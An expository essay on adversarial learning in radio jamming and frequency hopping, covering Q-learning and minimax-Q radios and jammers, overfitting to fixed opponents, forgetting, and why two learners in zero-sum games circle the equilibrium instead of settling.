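# Arms races between learning systems: what radio jamming research shows about robustness to adversaries who adapt

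## The jamming contest and the terms needed to follow it

Radio jamming is the deliberate transmission of interference to stop a receiver from decoding the messages meant for it. A standard defence is frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver move together from channel to channel in an order that the jammer, ideally, cannot guess. For more than a decade, engineers have used machine learning to design jammers that predict which channel a radio will use next, and radios that predict which channel will be jammed. Most contests between them are run in simulation rather than over the air.

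When both sides learn, each side's changes alter the environment the other is learning in, so a policy that used to work can fail even if the hardware and channels stay the same. Developers of AI systems face a similar difficulty when they attack their own models to look for failures (red-teaming), because a defence that resists every attack on a fixed list may still fail against an attacker who studies the defence. The radio contest is much simpler, and its smallest version has an exact solution.

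### Slots, channels and acknowledgements

Most studies share a basic model that divides time into slots and the radio band into channels. In each slot, the radio (the transmitter and receiver together) picks a channel to transmit on, and the jammer picks one or more channels to fill with interference. Neither sees the other's choice first. Whether the message gets through depends on the strength of the signal relative to the noise and interference at the receiver. If the jammer is strong, the message is lost when the jammer has picked the radio's channel and gets through otherwise. The usual score is the success rate, the share of slots in which the message gets through.

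The receiver then sends back a short acknowledgement (ACK) or, if the message failed, a negative one (NACK). *A Collaborative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Anti-jamming Algorithm in Wireless Networks* (Yao and Jia, 2018) gives 0.98 milliseconds of each slot to transmission and 0.2 milliseconds to sensing the band, acknowledging and learning. The radio learns from the ACKs and NACKs, and often the jammer does too. *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Hu, 2025) simulates a jammer that intercepts them and scores +1 for every NACK and −1 for every ACK. This is intended as a worst case, since such a jammer always finds out whether its attack worked.

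Other details vary between papers, so their success rates are seldom comparable. *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which channels switch between good and bad. In one version, only two of the 16 channels are good in any slot, and each side observes only the channel it picked. A radio in this model can therefore fail even when no jammer is present.

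### Four kinds of jammer

A fixed-pattern jammer repeats a set sequence. It may stay on one channel, occupy a comb of spaced channels, or sweep across the band in order. Yao and Jia's jammer swept five channels, spending 2.28 milliseconds (about two slots) on each. A radio that learns the sequence can avoid the jammer indefinitely. A random jammer has no sequence to learn, and the radio's actions don't affect where it jams next. If the channels are equally good and the jammer picks each with equal probability, every radio policy does equally well on average.

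A reactive jammer follows a fixed rule for responding to what it senses. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) models one that transmits when it detects energy above a threshold. To save power, the jammer raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 after a slot in which it jams, then lowers it to 0.2 after a slot in which it doesn't. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021), a survey, reports experiments in which reactive jamming brought the throughput of real Wi-Fi networks close to zero. But the rule itself doesn't change, so a radio can learn to evade it. In one of Sagduyu and colleagues' simulations, with a single channel and noise-free sensing by the jammer, a learning radio kept its power low enough to escape detection. Its total reward was about 36,550, compared with about 430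 for a radio that always transmitted at full power.

A learning jammer changes its own rule based on results. *Competing Mobile Network Game* (Gwon, Dastangoo and colleagues, 2013) added this kind of jammer, which it calls "strategic", to the accepted list of constant, deceptive, random and reactive jammers. A deceptive jammer disguises its junk as legitimate packets. Papers do not always distinguish these types clearly. *Reinforcement Learning for Deceiving Reactive Jammers in Wireless Networks* (2021) divides jammers only into elementary ones, which use a predefined technique, and advanced ones, which adapt to the opponent's actions, and it classes reactive jammers as advanced. The "reactive" jammer in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk, 2026) already learns in a simple way, because it counts how often the radio has hopped from each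 channel to each other channel and jams the most likely next hop.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step, the learner observes a state (such as whether the jammer hit the last transmission), takes an action (such as choosing a channel or power level) and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The aim is to maximize total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted slightly.

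Q-learning does this with a table. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, with reward r and new state s′, the learner nudges the entry towards what it has just seen:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here the maximum is over the next actions a′, α sets the size of the nudge and γ discounts future rewards. Sagduyu and colleagues set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.95. The learner mostly takes the action with the highest entry, but it must sometimes explore by acting at random to discover when another action has become better. Sagduyu and colleagues' radio began by acting entirely at random and gradually reduced this to 1 percent of the time. Exploration lowers performance while the radio is doing it. With no jammer present, Wang and colleagues' radio found a good channel in about 95 percent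 of slots when it followed its trained policy, but in a little over 85 percent when it chose at random a tenth of the time.

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can handle inputs too varied to list, such as a picture of recent activity across the whole band. Actor-critic methods use two networks. The actor turns observations into probabilities over actions, and the critic estimates how much reward to expect. When an action leads to more reward than the critic estimated, training raises the actor's probability of taking it again.

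Ordinary Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if the rules of the environment stay the same. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman pointed out that this framework can treat a second player only as a fixed part of the environment, even if that player adapts. Ordinary Q-learning also looks for a single best action in each state, which may not exist against an opponent who is watching.

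### A game with two channels

The smallest version of the contest has two channels, A and B, and a jammer that can block one of them. If both sides pick the same channel the message fails; otherwise it gets through. The radio's score in a slot is therefore:

| | Jammer picks A | Jammer picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Radio picks A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Radio picks B** | 1 | 0 |

The two scores add up to one in every slot, so whatever one side gains, the other loses, and the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. If the radio picks A with probability p and the jammer picks A with probability q, the message gets through with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This probability is 1 − p if the jammer always picks A, and p if it always picks B.

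A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent policy. If the radio picks A 70 percent of the time, the jammer's best response is always to jam A, and the success rate falls to 0.3. If the radio always picks A, the rate falls to 0. The radio's worst case is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is largest at p = 1/2, where the success rate is 1/2 whatever the jammer does. The minimax criterion is to choose the policy with the best worst case. By the same argument, a jammer that tosses a fair coin holds any radio to 1/2. Each side can therefore guarantee the same success rate, 1/2, which is called the value of the game.

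The two coin-tossing policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each is a best response to the other. But when the radio uses p = 1/2, every jammer policy is a best response. The jammer therefore loses nothing by changing its policy, and two learners may not settle at the equilibrium.

The radio has to toss the coin again in every slot. A radio that alternates between channels A and B also uses each one half the time, but a jammer that has learned the pattern can block every message.

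The result extends to larger bands. If the jammer blocks M of K equally good channels, a radio that hops uniformly at random succeeds in a fraction 1 − M/K of slots against any jammer. In *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers*, Chen and Zhou (2026) use M/K as a baseline and measure a policy's exposure by how far its chance of being hit exceeds it.

Grekhov and colleagues' result looks different by the same standard. Their radio had 16 channels and faced a jammer that blocks one at a time, so uniform hopping guarantees 93.75 percent. The radio reached 96.3 percent against a strong jammer and 97.3 percent against a weaker one, which they attribute mainly to near-uniform hopping. But a jammer choosing channels at random would hit a uniform hopper in 6.25 percent of slots, and theirs hit the radio in only 2.7 to 3.7 percent. The radio had evidently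 learned to avoid this particular predictor, and the gain over 93.75 percent could be lost if the jammer switched to another. Their measure of unpredictability would not reveal this problem, because it reflects only how evenly the radio uses the channels (the reward includes a small bonus for this). A predictable sweep from channel 1 to channel 16 would get the maximum score.

Real links also differ from the textbook game in ways that change the equilibrium. Channels vary in quality, and hopping takes time. *Intelligent cognitive radio jamming* (2014) measured 0.3 seconds of silence per hop on handheld military-style radios. When each side's payoff also accounts for its own hopping and power use, the game is no longer zero-sum.

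Regret is the gap between a learner's total score and the score of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The term comes from the study of learners that play for a long time without a model of their opponent. If the jammer blocks A in 60 of 100 slots and B in the other 40, always using B would have delivered 60 messages, so a radio that delivered 50 has a regret of 10. Some algorithms keep regret growing more slowly than the number of slots, even against a hostile opponent. In the two-channel game, this is enough to secure the value in the long run, because the channel the jammer blocked less often was open in at least half the slots.

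But regret is calculated with the jammer's past moves held fixed. If the radio had stayed on B, a responsive jammer would have moved there too. Chen and Zhou treat frequency hopping as a regret problem in which the radio learns only how its chosen channel performed. They compare their method with simpler learners on the history that actually occurred, and note that the history would have been different if those learners had chosen the channels. Their radio also sees the jammer's channel probabilities before it hops, information that few real radios could rely on having.

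### From minimax-Q to learning on both sides

Littman's minimax-Q adds the missing second player. It keeps a table entry for every pair of learner and opponent actions, and in each state it solves a small matrix game like the one above instead of taking the highest entry. The solution gives a probability for each of the learner's actions, so the learner can choose at random when the game requires it. Radio researchers later adopted the method, and in 2011 B. Wang and three co-authors used it to solve a game between a radio and a hostile jammer.

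Two years later, Gwon and colleagues simulated a contest between two whole networks, Blue and Red. Each had two communicating nodes and two jammers on ten channels, and could earn at most four points per slot. Blue learned with minimax-Q, Nash-Q or friend-or-foe Q-learning. Nash-Q also estimates the opponent's policy and can handle games that are not zero-sum. In friend-or-foe Q-learning, each node decides for itself and needs to know only which nodes are on its side. All three methods settled within about 1,000 of the 2,000 slots. Minimax-Q settled faster than Nash-Q and scored slightly higher, and friend-or-foe learning came close to both without central control.

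Gwon and colleagues concluded that minimax-Q suits an aggressive environment better than Nash-Q. Their evidence is weak because Red never learned. It either stayed on preset channels, in which case its average reward fell towards zero, or picked channels at random, which made Blue's task harder. Neither version of Red could exploit a predictable policy the way an aggressive opponent would.

Soon after, *Intelligent cognitive radio jamming* studied a game in which both sides learned. Each player could respond to how often the other had made each choice, a method called fictitious play, or learn from its own payoffs alone. Tracking the opponent helped the jammer a good deal but barely helped the transmitter, which suggested that the transmitter's best policy against a learning jammer is close to random, as one would expect from the two-channel game. Deep networks followed when Xiao and colleagues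 (2017), in *Two-dimensional Anti-jamming Mobile Communication Based on Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a deep Q-network that reuses experience from similar situations to shorten early exploration. In 2020, Wang and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning on both sides of the channel-access problem, to their knowledge for the first time. The more recent jammer in *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026) learns to balance disruption against the risk of detection, because a detected jammer has to find the link again on a new channel.

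### Beating an opponent and withstanding one

A learner can have a near-perfect record against a given opponent and still fail completely against one that responds to it. Littman showed this with a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. One player trained by Q-learning and another by minimax-Q, each for a million steps against an opponent that moved at random. The Q-learner won 99.4 percent of its games against that opponent, and the minimax-Q player won 99.3 percent.

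The Q-learner had scored a tenth of a percentage point higher than the minimax-Q player on the first test. Littman then froze each policy and trained a fresh challenger to beat it. The Q-learner won none of its roughly 5,500 games against its challenger. Its policy was deterministic, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q player won 35 percent of its games. A fully trained minimax policy would guarantee 50 percent, and Littman attributed the shortfall to too little training.

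## What goes wrong when a learner trains against one fixed opponent

Littman's Q-learner lost every game to its challenger, even though its learning algorithm had worked as intended. It had learned to beat the fixed opponent it trained against. A radio policy trained against a fixed jammer can fail in the same way.

### How the opponent becomes part of the environment

Suppose a jammer follows the same rule throughout training. Even if the rule is complicated or involves chance, each possible next event has a fixed probability given what has happened so far. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) points out that finding a best response to fixed opponents reduces to a form of Markov decision process (MDP). This is the standard problem for a single learner, in which the next state depends only on the current state and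 the learner's action. The radio can then use any reinforcement learning algorithm to find a best response to the jammer.

An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy. In each state, some action has the highest expected future reward, and choosing at random among actions can't do better on average than always taking that one.

A predictable radio does worse against an opponent who watches and responds to its behavior. A fixed opponent doesn't respond, so predictability never lowers the reward, and the radio cannot learn to avoid being predictable. Exploration makes the radio less predictable for a while, but its only purpose is to gather information, and most training schedules reduce it to a few percent or less.

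### Ten channels and a sweeping jammer

Suppose a radio can use ten equally good channels, and a jammer sweeps through them in order, blocking one per slot and returning to channel 1 after channel 10. The radio can sense which channel the jammer has just blocked, and it scores 1 for each message that gets through. If the radio picks a channel uniformly at random in each slot, it succeeds in 90 percent of slots against this jammer or any other that blocks one channel at a time.

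Suppose the radio now trains by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95. If the jammer has just blocked channel 4, it will block channel 5 next, and the other nine channels are safe. A radio that always avoids the jammer earns a reward of 1 in every slot, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Choosing channel 5 loses one message, so the table entry for that choice settles at 19, while the entries for the other nine channels settle at 20. Hopping at random forever gives a discounted total of only 18.

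The radio picks the channel with the highest entry, and when nine are tied, small estimation errors or a detail of the code decide which one it uses. If the radio settles on the channel the jammer has just left, it succeeds in every slot. But a jammer can defeat this radio by staying on one channel, because the radio will then choose the blocked channel in every slot. A learning jammer could discover this, and a jammer stuck on one channel by a fault would do it by accident.

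| Radio's policy | Success against the sweeper | Success against a jammer that has learned the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hop at random among all ten channels | 90% | 90% |
| Always take the channel the jammer has just left | 100% | 0% |
| Hop at random among the nine safe channels | 100% | 88.9% |

The last policy gets the full benefit of knowing the sweep and gives up very little, because a jammer that has learned the policy can do no better than guess among nine channels. But training against the sweeper doesn't favour this policy over the one that a stationary jammer defeats, since both are worth exactly 20 against the sweeper. If one channel were slightly clearer than the rest, training would favour the predictable policy of using that channel whenever it was safe.

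Simulated radios learn such sweeps easily. In *Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting in Jamming Mitigation*, Davaslioglu, Kompella and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of radio against a jammer that swept four channels. Random hopping would succeed 75 percent of the time. A deep Q-network succeeded more than 95 percent of the time, and an actor-critic method avoided every collision after only about three rounds of training. The researchers attributed these results mostly to the jammer's predictability.

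The radio in *Recurrent Neural Network-based Anti-jamming Framework for Defense Against Multiple Jamming Policies* (2022) first identifies the type of jammer and then picks a countermeasure. It recognised a sweeping jammer perfectly after five slots. It did worse against a random jammer, even after identifying it correctly, because it couldn't predict which channel the jammer would jam next. Its advantage came from prediction, so it would last only as long as the predictions held. Wang and colleagues saw a radio that had learned a fixed pattern of good and bad channels suddenly lose this kind of advantage when it first met a learning jammer.

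Training a radio against a jammer that exploits its habits restores some of the reward's missing penalty for being predictable. Grekhov and colleagues trained their radio this way, against a hop-counting jammer. The radio loses 2 points when the jammer hits it. It also earns a bonus of at most about 0.055 points per slot for hopping evenly, which is meant to keep it from settling on one or two channels.

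Even so, this radio may be more predictable than it looks. Its network's only input is the current channel, and apart from 5 percent random hops, the radio moves to the channel with the highest estimated value. At any moment, then, each channel is followed by a fixed next channel except when the radio hops at random, and the jammer's counts would soon reveal that pattern. The radio probably stays ahead because it keeps learning, so the pattern has changed by the time the jammer has learned it. The reported success rate covers the whole training run, so it doesn't show how well the radio would do with learning switched off.

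### A jammer that reacts, but always by the same rule

Sagduyu and colleagues criticise much of the earlier research for using jammers that ignore what the radio does. Against such a jammer, the radio's choice in one slot has no effect on where the jammer goes next, so the problem becomes a series of separate one-slot choices and the radio never learns that its actions have later consequences. They argue that policies trained this way fail when a sophisticated jammer adapts to the radio.

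They did not train such a policy for comparison, but it is easy to work out for their single-channel simulation. The radio chooses among 101 power levels from 0 to 1. Its reward is log₂(1 + SINR), the theoretical capacity of the link in bits per second per hertz, where SINR is the ratio of signal to interference plus noise at the receiver. The noise has a power of 0.1, and the jammer transmits at 100. If the jammer ignored the radio, more power would always bring more reward, in both clear and jammed slots, so the radio would learn to transmit at full power all the time. It would earn about 3.46 in each clear slot.

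Their actual jammer reacts to the radio's power, and full power triggers it every time. When the jammer is in the position nearer the transmitter, a full-power radio earns about 0.03 per slot, while a radio that stays just below the lower threshold earns about 1.54. Sagduyu and colleagues used full power as the baseline in this experiment, as an example of a radio that doesn't adapt, and the learning radio easily beat it. A radio trained against a jammer that didn't react to its power would also learn to transmit at full power, so the comparison supports their argument better than they say.

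Making the jammer reactive solves only part of the problem, because its rule for reacting is still fixed. In the two-channel version, the jammer stays on its channel with probability 0.8 after a hit and switches with probability 0.8 after a miss. A full-power radio that switches channels in every slot would avoid this jammer 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a radio that picks channels at random. But a jammer that learns could pick up the alternating pattern and block the radio in every slot.

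Sagduyu and colleagues' learning radio could adjust its power and its modulation (how densely it packs data into the signal) as well as its channel, so it may have found a subtler strategy than changing channels alone. Its total reward was 43,737, against 22,195 for a radio that changed channels periodically and kept its other settings fixed. This is good evidence that it learned the jammer's rule, but it doesn't show much about how the radio would cope with a different rule.

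The same group extended the work to teams of radios in *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues, 2025). They simulated ten transmitter–receiver pairs sharing four to ten channels with one reactive jammer. The radios shared information during training, then each acted on what it could sense. When training was paused, they still avoided one another and the jammer, and with plenty of channels their throughput came close to that of a perfectly informed controller. The learned policy, which Abolhassani and colleagues call robust, worked without further training or shared information, but the test jammer followed the same rule, with the same probabilities, as the one in training.

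### Learning jammers have the same weakness

A jammer can also adapt too closely to one opponent. In *Jamming Bandits*, Amuru, Tekin and colleagues (2014) designed a jammer that chooses its signal type, its power and the share of time it transmits, and judges each choice by the acknowledgements it overhears. They treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks among options whose average rewards are unknown.

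Against a radio with fixed settings, the jammer's regret provably grows more slowly than the number of slots, n. At best the bound grows roughly as n to the power 3/4, so the average regret per slot shrinks towards zero, but halving the bound on that average takes about 16 times as many slots. In simulation the jammer settled on nearly the same strategies that earlier work had derived with full knowledge of the radio. The same bound holds against a radio that draws its settings at random from an unchanging distribution, because each of the jammer's options still has a fixed average payoff.

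The jammer could not track the radio when it changed its power levels rapidly, because the jammer was averaging over its whole history, most of which no longer applied. Amuru and colleagues fixed this by having it learn only from a recent window of 25,000 time steps, although its performance then dipped each time the window reset. They also had a faster version that permanently discards options that perform poorly. Against a fixed radio, it converged in about 10,000 steps instead of more than 50,000. They chose not to use it against a changing radio because an option that performs poorly now may be the best one later.

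Most of the radios that changed their settings in these experiments did so without regard to the jammer. The researchers say their method can also follow a radio that raises its power when errors increase, but that radio also follows a fixed rule, so none of these radios was really an opponent. In a footnote, the researchers leave to future work the case in which the radio observes the jammer and responds strategically.

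A defence designed by hand can contain a similar hidden assumption. *PyJama* (2024), a study that trains jammers in simulation, includes a receiver that listens during two short silences in the transmission to estimate how the jammer's signal reaches its antennas. It then uses the estimate to cancel the interference. This works if the jammer is transmitting during the silences. The trained jammer learned not to transmit then, so the receiver measured only thermal noise and the defence was completely ineffective.

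### Detectors that meet unfamiliar attackers

One way to check for overfitting is to test a defence against attackers that were not in its training. *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* does this for a detector, a program that decides whether a link is being jammed and the radio should hop to another channel. (In computer security, a "zero-day" attack is one that defenders have not seen before.) The detector trained on four classes: normal transmission, a sequential jammer, a random jammer and a reactive jammer. In use, it creates a new class when a signal is too far from all the existing classes, and it continues to update itself as signals arrive.

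For the test, the researchers trained three new jammers by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for disrupting the link and penalising them when they appeared to have been detected. Across a range of signal qualities, the detector caught them with a probability of 0.86 to 0.92. For a benchmark method, which the researchers say works offline and must be given the number of new classes in advance, the probability was 0.68 to 0.76.

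This is a fairer test than testing again on the known classes, but the three jammers have much in common. They came from the same algorithm with different random starts, and they chose among the same eight combinations of power and waveform. The word "co-evolving" in the title is also an overstatement. The detector adapts during use, but the study treats each trained jammer as one fixed strategy and describes no further round in which the jammers train against the new detector.

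One of its results suggests that such a round could matter. The jammers' average reward was negative against the new detector and positive against the benchmark, which the researchers present as a success for the detector. But a negative reward would also push a learning jammer to try something else. The experiment doesn't show whether the jammers would have found a way to lower the detection rate or whether the eight options contained nothing better.

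*ASGARD* (2026), a study of defences against attacks that tamper with a drone's control actions, shows how much a result can depend on which unfamiliar attack the testers choose. ARMOR, the defence it uses for comparison, trained only on attacks on pitch (forward or backward tilt). ARMOR completed 80 percent of missions when the attack moved to the gain control channel and 50 percent when it moved to thrust. When the attack moved to roll (sideways tilt), ARMOR completed only 18 percent and crashed in 81 percent. The study's own defence, also trained only on pitch attacks, completed 80 percent under the roll attack. Tests on gain alone would have shown the two defences fairly close, with ARMOR at 80 percent and the study's own defence at 91.

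### Forgetting earlier jammers

A radio that trains against one jammer after another may forget how to handle the earlier ones. A neural network uses the same weights for everything it learns, so training on a new task can overwrite what an old one needed. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Davaslioglu and colleagues tested for it with their four-channel radio. The jammer first swept the band, then switched to a ten-slot pattern that spread unequal amounts of power over several channels at once, then went back to sweeping. The researchers froze the networks before this last stage and measured how well each performed in it, averaging over five training runs. The reward for a slot ranged from −2, for fast modulation on a fully jammed channel, to 2, for the same modulation on a clear one.

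A radio that had trained on the sweeper and then on the second pattern scored 0.079, while one that had never trained on the sweeper scored 0.080, so the earlier training had left no measurable benefit.

A third radio used PackNet, a method that reserves part of the network for each task. After the first task, PackNet sets the least important half or three-quarters of the weights to zero, briefly retrains the rest and then freezes them. Only the weights set to zero can be trained on the next task. This radio scored 0.829, far higher than the others, although its results varied widely between runs (the paper reports a spread of ±0.597).

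The PackNet radio's score is also less impressive than it looks next to the other two. If the reported means are per slot, as their size suggests, a radio that hopped uniformly at random with the fast modulation would average 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.0 against the sweeper. It would score higher than the PackNet radio without learning anything about the jammer.

Forgetting can happen even when the opponent stays the same. In *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Cognitive Radio Applications*, Vangaru, Rosen and colleagues (2024) trained two jammers against a transmitter that hopped across ten channels in a fixed pattern. With deep Q-learning, the jammers learned the pattern quickly, but their performance dropped sharply at around 600 episodes. At 100 steps per episode, that is about 60,000 steps, which is also the capacity of the memory of past experience that the algorithm trains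 on. Vangaru and colleagues think the likely cause is that the memory had begun to discard its oldest entries, including some that the policy still depended on. The jammers appeared to recover with further training. Proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in each update, held up better in the same task.

Forgetting would be a serious weakness for a radio in a real contest. Davaslioglu and colleagues' jammer returned to its old pattern because the experimenters had scheduled it, but a learning jammer could return to an old pattern as soon as that pattern worked again.

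### Measuring overfitting to a training partner

A good score against a training partner can reflect general skill or familiarity with that partner's habits. Lanctot and colleagues devised a method called joint-policy correlation to separate the two. They train a pair of learners several times from scratch, changing only the random seed. They then pair the first player from each run with the second player from every run and record both players' total reward over 100 episodes. If D is the average for players that trained together and O is the average for players from different runs, the proportional loss is (D − O)/D.

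They applied this to simple grid-world games in which each player sees only part of the map. In laser tag, a player scores a point for hitting the other twice with a light beam. In the gathering game, players collect apples. In the path-finding game, both players score when both have reached their destinations.

| Game | Trained together | From different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
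| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Path-finding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

On the largest laser-tag map, players' joint reward fell by nearly three-quarters when they faced a player they hadn't trained with, even though that player had trained in the same way. The loss grew as the maps got larger and the players could see less of them. (Lanctot and colleagues report a loss of 62.5 percent on the middle map, but their averages give 61.) The loss almost disappeared in the gathering and path-finding games. The researchers say this is presumably because those games don't require players to coordinate.

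The measure would need to be changed for jamming. In the two-channel game, the radio's and jammer's scores always add up to one, so their total can't fall, whichever radio plays whichever jammer. A tester would have to compare the radio's success rate against its training partner with its success rate against jammers from other runs. The radio might even do better against these unfamiliar jammers, because its partner has had the chance to learn its habits. And unlike Littman's challengers, a jammer from another run has not trained specifically to beat the opponent it faces.

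Both players in these games learned throughout, so neither faced a fixed opponent, but in laser tag they still overfitted to each other. Letting the opponent learn is therefore not enough to produce a policy that works against other opponents.

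## Why two learners can chase each other in circles

Two players that keep learning against each other may never settle on a policy at all. The two-channel game is enough to show why.

Suppose the radio and the jammer both start on channel A and take turns switching to their best response. The radio moves to B, and every message gets through. The jammer follows it to B and blocks every message. The radio returns to A, the jammer follows, and after four moves both are back where they began. Each move gives the player who made it a perfect result against the opponent's current channel, but neither player ever settles on a policy. They also never reach the equilibrium, in which both choose channels by coin toss. When the jammer is on A, a coin toss would get only half of the radio's messages through, so the radio moves to B, which gets all of them through.

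### The same chase in small steps

Most learners change their policies gradually, so it might seem that smaller moves would let them settle. Write the radio's probability of picking A as 1/2 + u and the jammer's as 1/2 + v, so that u and v measure how far each has moved from a fair coin. Putting these into the formula for the success rate gives

success rate = 1/2 − 2uv

The radio does better than half when u and v have opposite signs, which means that the two sides favour different channels.

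Now let each side adjust its probability in the direction that helps it most, with a step size of η. The success rate changes by −2v for each unit of u, and the jammer, which wants the rate to fall, sees a slope of +2u. If both move at once, the new values are

u′ = u − 2ηv
v′ = v + 2ηu

The radio moves away from the channel the jammer favours, and the jammer moves towards the channel the radio favours. Squaring the two lines and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

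u′² + v′² = (1 + 4η²)(u² + v²)

So every step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + 4η²), which is always more than 1. At η = 0.1 the factor is about 1.02, and a distance of 0.1 grows to 0.5 in about 82 steps, while the players circle the equilibrium about two and a half times. At a distance of 0.5, one player can be picking the same channel in every slot.

With the step size reduced to 0.01, the same journey takes about 8,050 steps and 26 circuits. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the path is a circle around the equilibrium. If the players take turns, with the jammer responding to the radio's new probability instead of the old one, the path stays close to an ellipse around the equilibrium, neither growing nor shrinking.

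### Orbits in larger games

The circling also occurs in games with more than two channels. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a family of algorithms called "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned so far, then plays the mix of actions that maximizes this total minus a penalty for relying on only a few actions. One choice of penalty gives a gradient method much like the one above. Another gives multiplicative weights, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor that rises with the action's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

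Their main theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in continuous time, with an equilibrium that uses every action. In these games, almost every path returns as close as you like to its starting point, infinitely often. The proof uses a quantity that stays constant during play, the counterpart of u² + v², which stops the players from reaching the equilibrium or drifting off indefinitely. It also shows that a small cloud of starting points, measured in differences between the running totals, may stretch but never loses volume, so it can't collapse onto a single resting point. Poincaré proved in 1890 that a system with these properties keeps returning close to where it started.

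These learners do very well on regret, with an average that shrinks in proportion to 1/t whatever the opponent does. They still never settle, so low regret is not evidence that a pair of learners has stopped changing strategies.

The theorem needs a small change when the equilibrium leaves some actions unused. Suppose the band had a third channel that carried only one message in five even when it was clear. Neither side would use it at equilibrium. According to Mertikopoulos and colleagues, the players would gradually abandon it and keep circling over A and B. They can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which neither side randomizes, and an even contest over channels doesn't have one.

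Computers update in separate steps, and the two-channel calculation suggests that this makes matters worse. In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved that if the equilibrium uses every action, multiplicative weights moves away from it, towards policies that give some action almost no probability. This holds even if the players use different step sizes or reduce them over time. In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung (2018) independently proved a version for constant steps, however small. Each step adds a tiny error that pushes the players further from the equilibrium.

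Cheung also showed that a neglected action doesn't always stay neglected if the only equilibrium uses every action and the steps are small enough. At least two of the action probabilities repeatedly fall arbitrarily close to zero and then climb back above some fixed level. In a jamming contest, one side would almost stop using a channel, return to it, and then almost stop using it again. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that players also drift towards extreme policies when they update on randomly sampled actions, which is closer to a radio's situation.

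Each circuit can also take longer than the last. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) found that for gradient learners with two choices each, a measure of distance from equilibrium grows by a constant amount per circuit, and the time per circuit grows in proportion to that distance. The total number of steps therefore grows with the square of the number of circuits. A training run that stops after a fixed number of steps might end partway round a long circuit and appear to have converged.

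### An average that settles and a player that doesn't

While the players circle, the average of their policies can still approach the equilibrium. In the two-channel game, u and v both average to zero over each trip around the circle. More generally, if both players' average regret goes to zero in a zero-sum game, their average policies approach equilibrium. But Cheung points out that the usual proof that average regret goes to zero under multiplicative weights relies on shrinking the steps or choosing their size to suit the length of the run. With a constant step size, the proof only bounds the average regret by an amount proportional to the step.

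The oldest method of this kind is fictitious play, the rule from the 2014 jamming study. Each side plays a best response to the other's record so far. Suppose both sides in the two-channel game choose A whenever they are indifferent. The radio then uses A for 1 slot, B for 5, A for 9 and B for 13, with each run four slots longer than the last. After 4,950 slots, it has used A 49 percent of the time and got 49.5 percent of its messages through, both close to the equilibrium values. But it has spent the last 197 slots on B, and a jammer that responded to its current policy would block every message.

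Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge in every finite zero-sum game, and Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the remaining gap shrinks roughly as 1/√t, as *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts. In 2014 Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample that is the same, apart from labels, as a jamming contest over n equally good channels. If the players always break ties in the worst way, the gap shrinks only as t to the power −1/n, so with ten channels, halving it would take about a thousand times as many rounds. If they break ties by a fixed rule, Karlin's rate holds in this game, and halving the gap takes only four times as many rounds.

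It doesn't hold in general. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025), Yuanhao Wang built a game with ten actions per side in which the gap shrinks only as t to the power −1/3, with no ties after the first step. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) then showed that the power can be as close to zero as you like.

A player that keeps a table of action frequencies can easily play its average strategy by drawing each action from the table. This is harder for a neural network, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't produce a network that averages their behavior. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes an exact method, which is to pick one of the past policies at random at the start of each game and follow it to the end. This requires storing every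 past network.

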